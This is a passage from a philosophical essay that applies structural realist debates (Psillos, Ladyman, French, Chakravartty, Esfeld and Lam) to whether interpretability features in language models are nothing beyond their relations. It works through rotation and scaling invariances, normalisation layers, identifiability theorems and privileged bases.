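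Votsis reports that even Worrall came to doubt the distinction. In talks and in private, Worrall suggested that everything a theory asserts about unobservable things is structural, which leaves no other theoretical content to give up. Votsis disagrees, because structural realists need some non-structural content, such as the ether, for science to have discarded when it abandoned theories like Fresnel's.

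### The steps applied to a feature

The first step is that saying what a thing is means giving its properties and relations. This fits the way researchers describe features. To explain what the Golden Gate Bridge feature is, Templeton and colleagues described which inputs activate it, which features lie near it, and what the model does when someone clamps it. The dictionary also contains the entries of the feature's direction vector. A researcher with only those entries could not yet say that the feature had to do with a bridge. The natural answer to "What is this feature?" seems to include both what it does and which direction it is.

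The second step, that a full specification leaves nothing out, is hard to deny, but mainly because "all of its properties and relations" includes so much. The specification of the bridge feature would include its entries and norm, its full causal profile, its history in training, and its connection to the actual bridge. Any further fact about what the feature is will concern either a property or a relation, so it should already be in the specification. Lewis's quiddities are not an obvious exception, because they seem to belong to the chip and not to the feature.

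The claim that people can know a thing's properties is more convincing for features than for electrons. Besides the abstract pattern of relations among features, researchers know, for instance, that one of those relations is an angle. Votsis's definition counts this as a fact about nature. Researchers usually know the pattern of angles only because they calculated it from the vectors' entries, just as physicists learn that a proton has more mass than an electron by comparing the two masses.

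Votsis could reply that his view covers only unobservable things, and that features are not unobservable in his broad sense because researchers can measure activations and read entries. In that case, epistemic structural realism puts no limit on what people can know about the entries. Langton could still object that a printout shows only how the hardware affects an instrument. Psillos accepts this but draws the opposite conclusion from Langton's, because he holds that people learn what things are like from what they do.

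Epistemic structural realism about features therefore faces a problem, at least for the properties that researchers can measure. Either these properties are part of a feature's nature and people can know them, or the view does not apply to them.

### The missing premise

Psillos's complete specification of a feature contains both properties and relations, so it doesn't follow that knowing all of a feature's relations is knowing the feature. If we can learn everything about a feature from the two together, we can learn everything from the relations alone only if the properties add nothing further.

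The claim about relations follows from Psillos's claim only if we add the premise that features have no non-relational properties. Psillos does not defend this premise, and he has no reason to want it.

In the pair of networks with swapped units, from the discussion of Lewis, the bridge feature has the direction (1, 0) in one network and (0, 1) in the other. A description that included only the angles between features, the inputs that activate the bridge feature and its effects on the output would be the same for both networks. A specification of the kind Psillos describes would also include the direction's entries, so it would differ between the two networks.

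The relational description has missed something about the feature if (1, 0) is a property that the direction has by itself, because a person could then know all these relations without knowing that property. But if the entries only describe how the direction lies relative to the two units, they record one more relation, which a longer relational description could include. The norm raises the same question, because it belongs to the geometric profile but seems to be a property that a vector has independently of other vectors.

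If the entries do record a non-relational property, the swapped networks are also a counterexample to a weaker premise that might seem to be enough. On this premise, features have non-relational properties, but their relations determine what those properties are, so anyone who knew the relations could work out the rest. In the same way, someone who knows that a square has an area of 9 can work out that its sides are 3 long. The swapped networks are a counterexample because their entries differ even though the relations in the description are the same.

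This gap is easy to miss because "structure" has more than one meaning. Votsis defines a structure as a set of objects together with relations on that set, and notes that it may also include one-place properties, which an object has without reference to any other. Someone who holds that a feature is nothing beyond its structure can still think that it has a length and a direction of its own if structure includes such properties, but not if it includes only relations.

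Those who want the stronger conclusion could defend the missing premise in two ways. They could argue, as ontic structural realists do, that nothing in the world has a nature apart from relations, or at least that no such nature is fundamental. Or they could argue that features in particular have no such nature, perhaps because a direction in activation space is significant only in relation to other directions and to the rest of the network. Psillos's argument can't support the premise, because he meant it to protect our knowledge of properties, not to eliminate the properties themselves.

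## The view that a feature is nothing beyond its relations

Psillos's argument leaves open whether a feature has any properties besides its relations. Some philosophers deny that anything has such properties, or at least that they are fundamental. If these philosophers are right about features, a researcher who knew every relation of the Golden Gate Bridge feature would know the feature itself. But philosophers who treat relations as fundamental disagree about which relations matter and whether anything stands in them.

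### Objects as positions in a structure

Ladyman proposed in 1998 that structures are fundamentally all there is to the world, according to a review of Steven French's later book *The Structure of the World* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. *Remodelling structural realism* (French and Ladyman, 2003) defended this view and proposed to redescribe objects in structural terms. On the strictest version, there are no objects at all, and people speak of particles only because sentences need subjects. A milder version keeps objects as nodes whose existence depends on the relations around them. On either version, the bridge feature would be at most a position in a structure, much as one might say that the number 3 is nothing more than the position between 2 and 4.

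The main argument for this view comes from quantum physics. Suppose two particles of the same kind can each have either a low or a high energy. If they behaved like coins, there would be four arrangements: both low, both high, and two with one low and one high. In quantum statistics, those last two are a single arrangement. So if every arrangement is equally likely, two coins match half the time, but two photons match two-thirds of the time.

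Physicists can describe such particles either as individuals that nothing distinguishes or as things that are not individuals, and the physics does not settle which is right. Ladyman concluded that realists should believe in the structure rather than in objects with "such ambiguous metaphysical status". Chakravartty (2004), in *Structuralism as a form of scientific realism*, replies that physics also leaves open whether a table is a bundle of properties or some underlying thing that has them, and that nobody has stopped believing in tables for that reason. According to the survey *Ontic Structural Realism*, the claim that structure is fundamental seems difficult to maintain on the basis of present physics.

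In *Moderate structural realism about space-time*, Esfeld and Lam (2008) mention two arguments that depend less on physics. One is that everyone must accept some relations, such as distances, that do not follow from the intrinsic properties of things, so it is simpler not to add intrinsic properties as well. The other is that we should not believe in properties that nobody could know.

These arguments are weaker when applied to features. The two small networks with swapped units produce different printouts, so they are two distinct arrangements. The entries of a direction are easy to read, so the worry about unknowable properties doesn't apply to them. The argument from simplicity remains, but it works only if relations can do everything the entries do.

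French and Ladyman might seem bound to call the geometric profile complete, since it consists almost entirely of a feature's angles to other features. But French means more by "structure" than a fixed pattern. French, in *What is This Thing Called Structure?*, recalls that audiences kept asking him what structure was, and that he felt tempted to write this on the whiteboard:

$$[P, H] = 0$$

Here *P* swaps two particles and *H* governs how the system changes over time. The equation means that swapping the particles and then letting the system run gives the same result as letting it run and then swapping them. For French, structure consists largely of laws and symmetries like this one. The nearest thing to a law in a neural network is the computation that turns one layer's activations into the next layer's, and the angles between features don't include that computation. His view therefore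 fits the causal profile better than it fits the angles. Anyone who still holds that the angles are the whole structure has to accept that responding to text about a bridge is not part of what the bridge feature is.

### Properties as causal roles

Causal structuralists make a claim about properties instead of objects. They hold that a property is its causal role, so mass is nothing beyond resisting acceleration, responding to gravity and whatever else mass does. Sydney Shoemaker gave the classic statement in 1980, holding that a property's identity is "completely determined by its potential for contributing to the causal powers" of the things that have it (quoted in Chakravartty 2012, *Ontological Priority*). John Hawthorne discussed the view in 2001 under the name "causal structuralism".

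The best reason to accept causal structuralism is that it removes the ignorance that troubled Lewis. If mass is its causal role, then a property that did everything mass does would be mass, and the story about schmass would describe our own world under another name. Esfeld (2009), in *The modal nature of structures in ontic structural realism*, argues that anyone who rejects this view must count worlds as different even when nobody in them could detect the difference. A believer in quiddities can reply that differences may exist even if nobody can detect them. But it is hard to find any reason to believe that features have quiddities, so causal structuralism is easier to accept for features than for mass.

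The word "potential" in Shoemaker's definition means that a property's causal role includes what would happen in situations that never arise. Sugar, for example, is soluble even if nobody ever puts it in water. The causal profile also covers such situations, including clamping, so a causal structuralist could call the profile complete.

The causal profile covers only a feature's effects inside the network and on its output, so it excludes other effects, such as a printout on a researcher's screen. With those effects excluded, the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) in the swapped networks have the same role, and a causal structuralist should say that the two networks have the same feature. If effects on the screen counted, the roles would differ. The view would also face a problem if two features of one network could share a role, because on this view only a difference in role could make them distinct.

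Chakravartty points out that causal structuralism does not quite reduce properties to relations. An electron's power to repel other electrons seems to belong to it even when no others are around. So the view explains a property through possible relations but allows that the potential for those relations is intrinsic.

Features are different in this respect, because a feature has its powers only in combination with the rest of the network. In the first of the swapped networks, the activations (5, 0) and the weights (2, 0) give the word "bridge" a score of 10. If we change only the weights, to (0, 2), the score falls to 5 × 0 + 0 × 2 = 0. The direction has lost its power to raise the word's score, although the direction itself has not changed. A causal structuralist about features therefore comes closer to saying that features are nothing beyond their relations than a causal structuralist about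 electrons comes to saying the same of electrons.

### Chakravartty's semirealism

Chakravartty's own view, which he calls semirealism, is less extreme. He identifies structures with relations between causal properties, which dispose things to behave in certain ways. For example, the ideal gas law relates the pressure, volume and temperature of a gas. Someone who knows that heating a gas in a sealed flask raises its pressure knows something about the nature of pressure and temperature. Chakravartty therefore agrees with Psillos that people cannot know structure without knowing something about natures.

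But Chakravartty also thinks that a thing's properties are distinct from its relations, because it keeps those properties even when it isn't displaying them. Gas in a cold flask has the capacity to push harder when heated, even if nobody ever heats it. So he does not believe that things are nothing beyond their relations. On his view, learning a feature's relations teaches us about its nature. Its causal profile would reveal much of that nature, but the account would be complete only if it included every property that contributes to what the feature does.

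Papineau's complaint that belief in structure is no restriction at all might seem to apply to this view, since it allows knowledge of natures. Chakravartty answers that the view does restrict belief, because realists should believe only in the properties that their instruments have detected. He calls these *detection properties* and anything else that a theory attributes to things *auxiliary*. In Fresnel's optics, the intensity and direction of the light are detection properties and the ether is auxiliary. Intensity and direction survived the change of theory because scientists had causal contact with them. Chakravartty admits that it can be hard to tell the two kinds of property apart before a theory has changed.

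Researchers have detected the strength of the bridge feature and the effects of clamping it. The claim that its direction is one of the network's own units is more doubtful, because the clamping equation works for any direction, including one picked at random. To move this claim out of the auxiliary category, researchers would have to find effects that the dictionary's directions have and arbitrary directions lack. Clamping the bridge feature provides some evidence of such effects, since most random directions presumably would not make a model describe itself as a bridge.

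### What machine-learning papers seem to assume

Culcu tried to find out which of these positions machine-learning researchers assume. Culcu searched four databases, found 27 papers, and narrowed them to 10 and then to 5, partly by choosing papers that one researcher could follow without specialist training. Culcu then asked whether each paper treats neurons, features and weights as things in their own right or only as nodes in a graph, and whether it describes the network's structure as something people discover or impose.

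Three of the five papers were classified as structural idealist, meaning they treat structures as human constructs that help organise experience and make predictions. One was classified as eliminative (only structures exist) and one as non-eliminative (entities exist, but their positions define them). None were classified as structural realist.

French and Ladyman's view could still have been present in the sample, because Culcu reserves the term "structural realism" for structures that science discovers in nature. Their position is closest to Culcu's eliminative category, which contained one paper. Culcu also inferred the papers' assumptions partly from vocabulary, such as "uncover" or "construct", and a researcher can describe a network as a graph for convenience without believing that its nodes are nothing else. Including work on feature dictionaries might also change the results. Templeton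 and colleagues give features individual labels and write as though they were extracting something already present in the model, so Culcu's method might well place their work in the empty structural realism category.

### The objection that relations need things to relate

The usual objection to French and Ladyman is that relations need something to hold between, as a debt needs a debtor and a creditor. Chakravartty opens his 2012 paper with the scene in *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* where the Cat vanishes and leaves its grin behind, which Alice calls the most curious thing she ever saw. Esfeld and Lam accept the objection. They allow that a pattern of relations might exist by itself as an abstract entity, but say that a relation in the physical world has to hold between particular things. They think that without such things, French and Ladyman cannot distinguish the structure of the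 world from a piece of mathematics.

Psillos (2006), in *The Structure, the Whole Structure, and Nothing but the Structure?*, develops the objection by separating the places in a structure from what fills them. A coach can describe the position of goalkeeper in a football team without having anyone in mind. Whoever fills the position has properties that the description omits, such as a height and a date of birth, and only a player can stop a shot. Psillos argues that structures likewise need objects, that these objects have properties beyond their places, and that abstract places cause nothing. If structure has effects only because objects fill its places, then something exists besides structure.

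French answers that he believes in physical structure, not mathematical structure, though he grants that the two are hard to tell apart. Ladyman and Don Ross considered what makes a structure physical and wrote, "That is a question that we refuse to answer." French also complains that people constantly ask structural realists what structure is but almost never ask their critics what an object is, although philosophers don't agree on that either. The complaint is fair, but the lack of a good theory of objects is not evidence that relations can exist without objects.

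### Thin objects

The usual argument for intrinsic properties is that relations need things to relate, and that those things must be something in themselves. Esfeld and Lam accept the first claim but reject the second. On their 2008 view, an object is only what stands in its relations, and objects and relations depend on each other. For instance, if A is bigger than B and heavier than C, those relations distinguish A from B and C. Esfeld and Lam compare objects to beliefs, whose content many philosophers think depends on their logical connections with other beliefs.

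Chakravartty doubts that such thin objects are objects. He considers a diagram of dots joined by lines, in which each dot has a different pattern of connections. For example, one dot might be the only one joined to three others that have two, three and four lines. This description identifies a place in the diagram, but if the dots stand for physical things, it doesn't identify what occupies that place. Chakravartty concludes that something with no intrinsic properties is nothing, so the view that there are thin objects reduces to French and Ladyman's view that there are no objects. French agrees that the first view reduces to the second, but he welcomes this result.

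Chakravartty anticipates the charge that he is assuming what he needs to prove. The charge has some merit, because Esfeld and Lam deny that an object must have something intrinsic. They changed their position in *Ontic structural realism as a metaphysics of objects* (2010), where they say that relations are ways in which objects exist, much as a grin is a way for a face to be, and that people separate the two only in thought. The moderate view is still part of the debate about physics, and *Moderate Ontic Structural Realism about the Nature of Spacetime* (Luty 2026) examines what it implies for points of space and time.

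The revised view gives less support to the claim that knowing a feature's relations is knowing the feature. Esfeld and Lam now allow that objects may have intrinsic properties, as long as those properties don't settle which object is which. They made this change partly because the mass and charge of a particle look intrinsic. If features were thin objects of this kind, a person could know all their relations and still not know some of their properties.

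### Structure that is causal from the start

Esfeld responds to Psillos's point about causation by arguing that physical relations can themselves have causal powers. Two particles can be in an entangled state, which belongs to the pair and not to either particle. Esfeld suggests that such a state is a disposition to produce definite, correlated results. Having causal powers also distinguishes physical structures from mathematical ones, which don't cause anything. However, his clearest example depends on a disputed version of quantum theory in which entangled states break down spontaneously.

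A network computes the score for the word "bridge" as the inner product of the activation and the weights. Neither list of numbers produces the score alone. The score depends on how the two lists are related, which seems to support Esfeld, who would say that the relation has the power to produce it. But the computer stores both lists in its memory, so the relation still has things to relate, and Chakravartty would say that the properties of those things produce the score together. No experiment on the network could decide between the two views, because Esfeld and Chakravartty agree about every result.

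### Whether the vector fills a place or is one

Psillos's distinction between places and their occupants can apply to features in two ways. The more natural way treats the causal role as the place and the vector as its occupant. One such role is "the direction that text about the bridge activates and that raises the score of the word 'bridge'". Different vectors fill this role in the swapped networks, so each vector has a property that the role leaves out, as Psillos would expect. The role also causes nothing by itself, because a network containing only a description of the role would have nothing to multiply by the weights.

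But a vector can also be a position in an abstract space. Many philosophers of mathematics think that a point in such a space is nothing beyond its relations to the other points, and Chakravartty grants this for the sake of argument. If a feature is such a point, it is occupied by a physical state of the chip, such as a pattern of electric charge. This avoids the problem of having relations with nothing to relate, because the relations hold between states of the chip. A person could therefore believe that features are only positions while believing in ordinary objects everywhere else, without needing French and Ladyman's arguments from quantum physics.

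The difficulty is that mathematical points cause nothing, but clamping the bridge feature changes what the model writes. If the feature is a point, the chip causes all the effects and the feature only describes what the chip does. If the feature is the physical state that occupies the point, it has effects, but it also has properties beyond its position, such as being made of charge rather than magnetism.

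If nothing beyond its relations makes a feature what it is, the best way to explain how it can do causal work is to treat it as a kind of physical state that different chips can share. Biologists treat genes similarly. Esfeld mentions genes in the bacterium *E. coli* for which different DNA sequences produce the same protein, though at slightly different speeds or with different accuracy. Two makes of chip can likewise run the same model at different speeds and with different rounding errors. These small differences belong to the chips, but each chip has a physical state with real effects, so the feature can do causal work.

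It remains unclear what two chips must share to have the same feature. If they only need to share the causal role, the swapped networks have the same bridge feature and the entries don't matter. If they must also share the entries, then a feature is nothing beyond its relations only if the entries record relations too.

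## Whether direction and norm belong to a feature by itself

The most obvious candidate for something a feature has by itself is its list of printed entries. A researcher can read them without looking at any other feature, and they differ between the two swapped networks even though the angles, activating inputs and effects are the same. Other candidates are the direction the entries describe, the norm, and the physical state that stores the entries in a chip. What the feature represents might be another, although that is its content and not a property of the vector.

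A vector's entries don't look intrinsic, because they depend on the choice of axes. In the vector (3, 4), the 3 is the vector's inner product with the first axis, (1, 0), and the 4 is its inner product with the second, (0, 1). Along a different pair of axes, (0.6, 0.8) and (−0.8, 0.6), the same vector has the entries (5, 0).

This doesn't settle the matter, because people often describe an intrinsic property by comparing it with something else. The Celsius scale describes how hot an iron bar is by comparing it with freezing and boiling water, but the bar would be just as hot if no water existed. Perhaps the entries likewise describe, indirectly, a property that the vector has by itself, namely its direction.

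### How much the inner products fix

A theorem of linear algebra shows what a full table of inner products leaves open. Suppose that two lists of vectors in the same space, *v*₁ to *v*ₙ and *w*₁ to *w*ₙ, have the same inner products:

$$v_i\cdot v_j = w_i\cdot w_j \quad \text{for every } i \text{ and } j$$

This includes the cases where *i* and *j* are equal, which give the squares of the norms. Then there is a matrix *Q* that turns the first list into the second:

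$$w_i = Q\,v_i \quad \text{for every } i, \qquad \text{with } Q^\top Q = I$$

Mathematicians call such a matrix *orthogonal*. It rotates the space, reflects it, or does both, so it preserves lengths and angles.

The theorem holds because the squared length of a weighted sum depends only on the weights and the inner products, so the same weights give sums of equal length in both lists. We can therefore pair each sum from the first list with the sum from the second that has the same weights. If two sets of weights give the same vector in the first list, the difference between their sums has length zero there, and therefore in the second list too, so they also give the same vector in the second list. The pairing preserves every length, and we can extend it to the rest of the space by pairing directions perpendicular to the first list with directions perpendicular to the second.

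The geometric profiles of all 33,554,432 features in a feature dictionary therefore together determine the whole arrangement of directions, except for its rotation and reflection. The profile of the Golden Gate Bridge feature alone determines much less, because it omits the angles between the other features.

The theorem also applies to a list of one vector. The only inner product is then the vector's product with itself, so any two vectors of the same norm can be rotated into each other. Unlike the temperature of an iron bar, a vector's direction depends on there being something else for it to point towards or away from.

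The idea that a feature has an absolute direction resembles Isaac Newton's view that bodies have absolute positions in space. Gottfried Leibniz objected that nobody could detect the difference if the whole universe were somewhere else, with everything in it the same distance apart. Rotating a whole activation space is easier to detect, since the numbers in the printout change. They change because the vectors now lie differently relative to the axes, which is a change in a relation.

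### Rotating and stretching

A small example shows how rotation differs from stretching an axis, which is a more drastic change. Let *a* = (3, 0) and *b* = (1.2, 1.6) be the contributions of two features, and suppose a later part of the network reads a vector by taking its inner product with the weights *u* = (1, 2). We can rotate all three vectors by 90 degrees, or we can double the first entries of *a* and *b* and halve the first entry of *u* to compensate.

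| | Original | Rotated | Stretched |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | (3, 0) | (0, 3) | (6, 0) |
| *b* | (1.2, 1.6) | (−1.6, 1.2) | (2.4, 1.6) |
| *u* | (1, 2) | (−2, 1) | (0.5, 2) |
| Norm of *a* | 3 | 3 | 6 |
| Norm of *b* | 2 | 2 | 2.88 |
| Cosine of *a* and *b* | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.83 |
| Reading of *a* | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Reading of *b* | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |

The rotation changes only the entries. The stretch changes the norms and the cosine as well, yet the later part of the network receives exactly the same numbers. In general, if an invertible matrix *A* changes the activations, the reading weights have to change by the transposed inverse of *A*:

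$$h' = A h, \qquad u' = A^{-\top} u, \qquad u' \cdot h' = u \cdot h$$

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action*, Yao, Li and Liu (2026) work out which common measurements each kind of transformation preserves. Rotations and reflections preserve norms, distances and angles. Combined with uniform scaling, they still preserve angles but not norms. Invertible matrices in general preserve neither, but they do preserve whether vectors lie on one line or in one plane, and whether one is a weighted sum of others.

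Yao and colleagues also point out that a vector the network adds to an activation and a set of weights that reads an activation are different kinds of object, although a computer stores both as lists of the same length. In the example, the stretch doubles the first entry of *a* but halves the first entry of *u*, and the cosine between them falls from 0.45 to 0.24. Researchers often compare the two by cosine anyway, or read a property with a set of weights and then add those weights to the activation to change the property. Both practices assume a particular way of measuring length.

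An angle is a relation between two vectors, so it isn't intrinsic to either one. The example shows that the cosine of the angle between two features also depends on how length is measured, and so does a feature's norm.

### Normalisation layers

Whether a researcher can make these changes without altering what a network does depends on where in the network the changes are. In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, the layers pass information along in a running total called the *residual stream*. Templeton and colleagues found the bridge feature in this stream. Each component reads the stream through one matrix of weights and adds its result through another, so a researcher can cancel the effect of any rotation of the stream by changing those weights.

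The only obstacle is the normalisation layer that usually comes before each component. A common kind, RMSNorm, divides a vector by its root mean square, which is proportional to its norm. A rotation doesn't change the norm, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result. *SliceGPT* (2024) states this as a theorem and uses it to compress models. RMSNorm usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned number, which would make the order matter, but *QuaRot* (2024) explains that engineers can first move those numbers into the neighbouring weights.

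LayerNorm, an older kind of normalization, subtracts the average of the entries before dividing. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this singles out one direction, (1, 1, …, 1). However, *SliceGPT* shows how to move the subtraction into the neighbouring weights too, after which the model can be rotated freely.

Stretching a vector before normalising it and undoing the stretch afterwards, however, can give the wrong length. Dividing (3, 4) by its norm gives (0.6, 0.8). If we double the first coordinate, divide by the new norm of about 7.2, and then halve the first coordinate, we get about (0.42, 0.55), which is 31% too short. The same steps give the correct result, (0, 1), for the vector (0, 5). Because the size of the error depends on the vector, no fixed correction to the weights can remove it. *DOTResize* (2025) runs into this problem when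 merging neurons, and splits its matrices so that only an orthogonal part has to pass through the normaliser.

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) avoids the problem another way, by putting an additional matrix inside the normaliser to undo the stretch before the vector's length is measured. The normaliser therefore still measures the original length, so the network computes the same function even though its activations have different norms and angles.

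The normaliser uses one particular way of measuring length in the residual stream, so a feature's norm and angles there are more than a choice of notation. But this is because of the feature's relation to the normaliser, which is another part of the network.

Other parts of the same network lack even this support. An attention head sets how much one token draws on another by taking the inner product of a *query* vector and a *key* vector. Yao and colleagues note that in the basic design, a matching change to the queries can cancel any invertible change to the keys. Most current models use a version that encodes the tokens' positions, which allows fewer such changes but still some that alter angles. Yao and colleagues also discuss KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding keys according to their cosines with other keys. Two networks with identical outputs could lose different tokens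 once KeyDiff is added, but the cosines have this effect only because the added program computes them.

### The output layer

At the last step of a language model, there is no normaliser left to limit the changes. The model has a vector λ(*x*) for the text so far and a vector γ(*y*) for each word *y* that might come next, and the probability of the word is proportional to

$$\exp\big(\lambda(x)\cdot\gamma(y)\big)$$

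Park, Choe and Veitch (2023), in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models*, replace γ(*y*) with *A*γ(*y*) + β and λ(*x*) with *A*^(−⊤)λ(*x*), where *A* is any invertible matrix and β any fixed vector. The matrices cancel in the inner product of the two vectors. The vector β adds the same amount to every word's score, so it has no effect once the model turns the scores into probabilities. Because training adjusts the model only through these probabilities, Park and colleagues conclude that training does not determine an inner product for the space.

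An engineer can apply the stretch in the table to a standard model without adding parts, provided the model's output weights are separate from its input embeddings. The last normaliser multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. Doubling the first of these numbers and halving the first entry of every word's output vector changes many of the cosines but leaves every prediction the same.

Park and colleagues propose choosing an inner product that makes concepts orthogonal if they can vary independently, such as a word's language and whether it refers to a man or a woman. This still leaves one free number for each dimension of the space, and they admit that they have no principle for choosing these numbers. Yao and colleagues report that Golechha and co-workers also object that vectors in a space with many dimensions tend to be nearly orthogonal anyway, so orthogonality is weak evidence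 about how a model organises its concepts.

Other parts of training can reduce this freedom. Steck, Ekanadham and Kallus (2024), in *Is Cosine-Similarity of Embeddings Really About Similarity?*, study simple linear models that can be solved exactly. In some, the vectors can be rescaled without changing any prediction, so the cosines are arbitrary. In others, the cosines depend on the regularisation, a penalty on large weights. *In Defense of Cosine Similarity* (2026) replies that this freedom disappears if training keeps every vector at length 1. A stretch like the one in the table would break that rule, since it changes the length of *a* from 3 to 6 but the length of *b* only from 2 to 2.88. The angles then reflect something real about how the model was made, but it is a rule about all the vectors together.

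### What identical outputs guarantee

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that if two models give the same predictions, their last-layer vectors can differ only by an invertible matrix, provided the possible outputs are varied enough.

The proof uses pairs of words. The logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities of two words, *p* and *q*, is

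$$\big(\gamma(p)-\gamma(q)\big)\cdot\lambda(x)$$

If two models always give the same probabilities, this number is the same in both. When the vectors have *M* entries, the proof needs *M* pairs of words whose differences point in independent directions. For *M* = 2, three words are enough. The pairs give *M* equations, so a single matrix converts λ(*x*) in one model to λ(*x*) in the other for every text. Roeder and colleagues also trained small models twice on the same data and found that a linear map brought the two sets of vectors close together. The match improved with more data and larger networks.

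In *All or None*, Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues (2024) drop the condition about variety and allow the two models to have spaces of different sizes. The guarantee then covers only the parts of the vectors that affect the predictions, and the rest can differ in other ways. The step from "easy" to "easiest" may therefore be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest" in one model but not in another. But Marconato and colleagues also define versions of such properties in terms of the predictions, and prove that, under suitable conditions, either all models with the same predictions have them or none do.

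Real models never match exactly, and a near match in probabilities guarantees little about the vectors. But *Logit Distance Bounds Representational Similarity* (2026) shows that if the raw scores are close enough, the vectors are close to being related by a matrix. None of these results determines the angles between the vectors at the last layer. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (2026) states that next-word prediction determines these vectors at best up to an invertible linear map, "not a rotation".

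For earlier layers, including the one with the bridge feature, Nelson, Fumero and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning*, have a result that does preserve angles. They show that two ideally trained models with the same outputs have nearly the same internal vectors, up to rotation, reflection and shifting, if the later layers neither stretch nor squeeze small distances very much. The possible mismatch is proportional to

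$$\sqrt{2L+L^2}$$

where *L* is 0 if the later layers preserve small distances exactly. At *L* = 0.1 the root is about 0.46, and at *L* = 0.01 it is still 0.14, so the guarantee weakens quickly as the later layers begin to distort distances. Nelson and colleagues say that this condition is difficult to test in practice. If it holds, angles between features are more than an accident of one training run, but they owe this to how later layers treat distances.

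Nelson and colleagues can also remove the remaining rotation by rescaling the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, then finding axes along which they vary independently. When this works, only the order and signs of the axes remain undetermined. But the axes depend on the data, so a coordinate along one of them describes how the vector relates to the inputs.

Yao and colleagues consider the objection that a laboratory has one particular network with one set of weights, and that the angles between its features are facts about that network, even if other networks might have the same outputs. They accept the objection, but say that such an angle is a fact about the weights and the training procedure, not about the function the network computes. Anyone who wants to attribute the angle to something more general should check that it is stable when training is repeated.

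Testing whether a property affects a network's outputs doesn't settle whether the property is intrinsic. A chess piece's weight is intrinsic to it, even though weight plays no role in the rules of chess. Similarly, a property that makes no difference to the outputs could still belong to a feature by itself, so direction and norm have to be judged separately.

### Norm

The norm is more plausibly intrinsic than the direction. It depends only on the vector's inner product with itself, so it involves no other vector, and rotation doesn't change it.

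The norm of a vector in a feature dictionary is a convention, since a strength of 4 on a vector of length 0.5 contributes the same as a strength of 2 on a vector of length 1. Every vector in the bridge feature's dictionary has norm 1, so if a feature's norm were its intrinsic nature, all 33,554,432 features would have the same nature.

The length of the contribution is more promising, because it is 2 in both cases. Researchers who steer a model by adding a vector to its activations have to choose this length. Yao and colleagues compare two steering methods. One rescales its vectors to a common length for different behaviours and the other does not, so the same setting means different things in each. They also describe work by Arditi and co-workers, who found a direction that controls whether a model refuses a request. The vector's length mattered when the researchers added it to an activation,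 but not when they removed everything along that direction.

Even the length of a feature's contribution matters only relative to the rest of the activation. *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduces RMSNorm and shows that multiplying the normaliser's input by a positive number leaves its output unchanged. If a feature contributes a vector of length 2 to an activation of length 20, doubling everything in the stream makes that 4 out of 40, and later components receive the same input as before. A contribution of length 2 would matter much more in an activation of length 5. Activations in the residual stream also tend to grow from layer to layer, so the same added vector has less effect in later layers.

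A contribution can have a length that the network ignores, but only given a way of measuring length, as the stretched example shows, where *a* goes from 3 to 6. Similarly, a house has a price without being compared to any particular other house, but it wouldn't have one without a market. If the way of measuring counts as part of the space in which the feature exists, then the length is intrinsic, but it is a single number that doesn't determine the feature's direction.

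How we measure length can also affect which features are in the dictionary. Yao and colleagues show that after any invertible change to the activations, we can adjust a sparse autoencoder to keep all its feature strengths the same. But its training minimises the squared length of the error, which can change. An error of (0.1, −0.1) has a squared length of 0.02, but after the first axis is stretched by 2, its squared length is 0.05. Training on the stretched activations would penalise errors along the first axis more heavily, so the autoencoder might learn different directions.

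### Networks with special axes

In some parts of a network, the axes are more than a choice researchers make when they write vectors down. Many networks use a function called ReLU, which replaces every negative entry with zero. Applied to (3, −4), it gives (3, 0). If we first rotate the vector by 90 degrees to (4, 3), ReLU leaves it unchanged, and rotating back gives (3, −4) instead of (3, 0). Researchers say that such a layer has a *privileged basis*, meaning that its axes, the individual neurons, matter to what it computes.

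Some freedom remains even here. *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) uses the fact that if a function treats each entry separately, reordering the entries only reorders the results. This is why the units in the earlier pair of networks could be swapped. With ReLU, we can also double a neuron's activation and halve its outgoing weights without changing the output. In the earlier network, the bridge unit's activation of 5 would become 10, its weight of 2 would become 1, and the word "bridge" would still get a score of 10.

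In large models, certain coordinates of the residual stream take values up to 20 times larger than any others, even though the stream shouldn't have special axes, because new weights can undo a rotation. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that in the later layers of several language models, one to five coordinates account for most of the variation in cosine similarity between words. In the eleventh layer of BERT, cosines computed after removing one coordinate explained less than 5% of the variation in the original cosines.

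Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause in a model with 200 million parameters. Its residual stream had 1,280 coordinates, and in a typical layer between 20 and 60 of them sometimes took extreme values. If features pointed in random directions, the entries of an activation should roughly follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis (a measure of how common extreme values are) of 3. The activations' kurtosis was far higher, but it fell to almost exactly 3 when the researchers rotated the activations at random.

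They then tested several explanations for the extreme values. Replacing LayerNorm with a version that treats all directions alike did not remove them. They also rotated the weights of a trained model to see whether it relied on its original axes. The rotation hardly changed the model's average prediction error, which varied much more between training runs with different random starting points. Finally, they trained models with fixed random rotations built in, and these did as well as the ordinary one. The trained network has special axes in its residual stream but evidently doesn't need them.

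Elhage and colleagues provisionally blamed Adam, the method that adjusted the weights during training. Adam scales the adjustment to each weight separately, so the result depends on the axes along which the weights are stored. A later post, *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer*, compares Adam with stochastic gradient descent, a simpler method, in a thought experiment. If we rotate a network's parameters, train it, and undo the rotation, stochastic gradient descent gives the same model as training without the rotation, but Adam gives a different one.

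These findings show that entries aren't always arbitrary, but the entries still aren't intrinsic. In a ReLU layer, an entry describes how a vector lies relative to a particular neuron, and this relation has effects because of how the neuron behaves. In the residual stream, a large entry describes how the vector lies relative to the axes that Adam used. A rotated copy of the finished network would have different entries and behave nearly the same, although the two copies could diverge if training resumed with Adam. A feature's entries therefore depend on more of the network and its history than its angles do.

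This also answers the question about the swapped networks, because the entries that differ between them are relations to the two units. Once we include a vector's inner products with all the axes, its relations determine it completely, so two different vectors in the same space can't share all of them.

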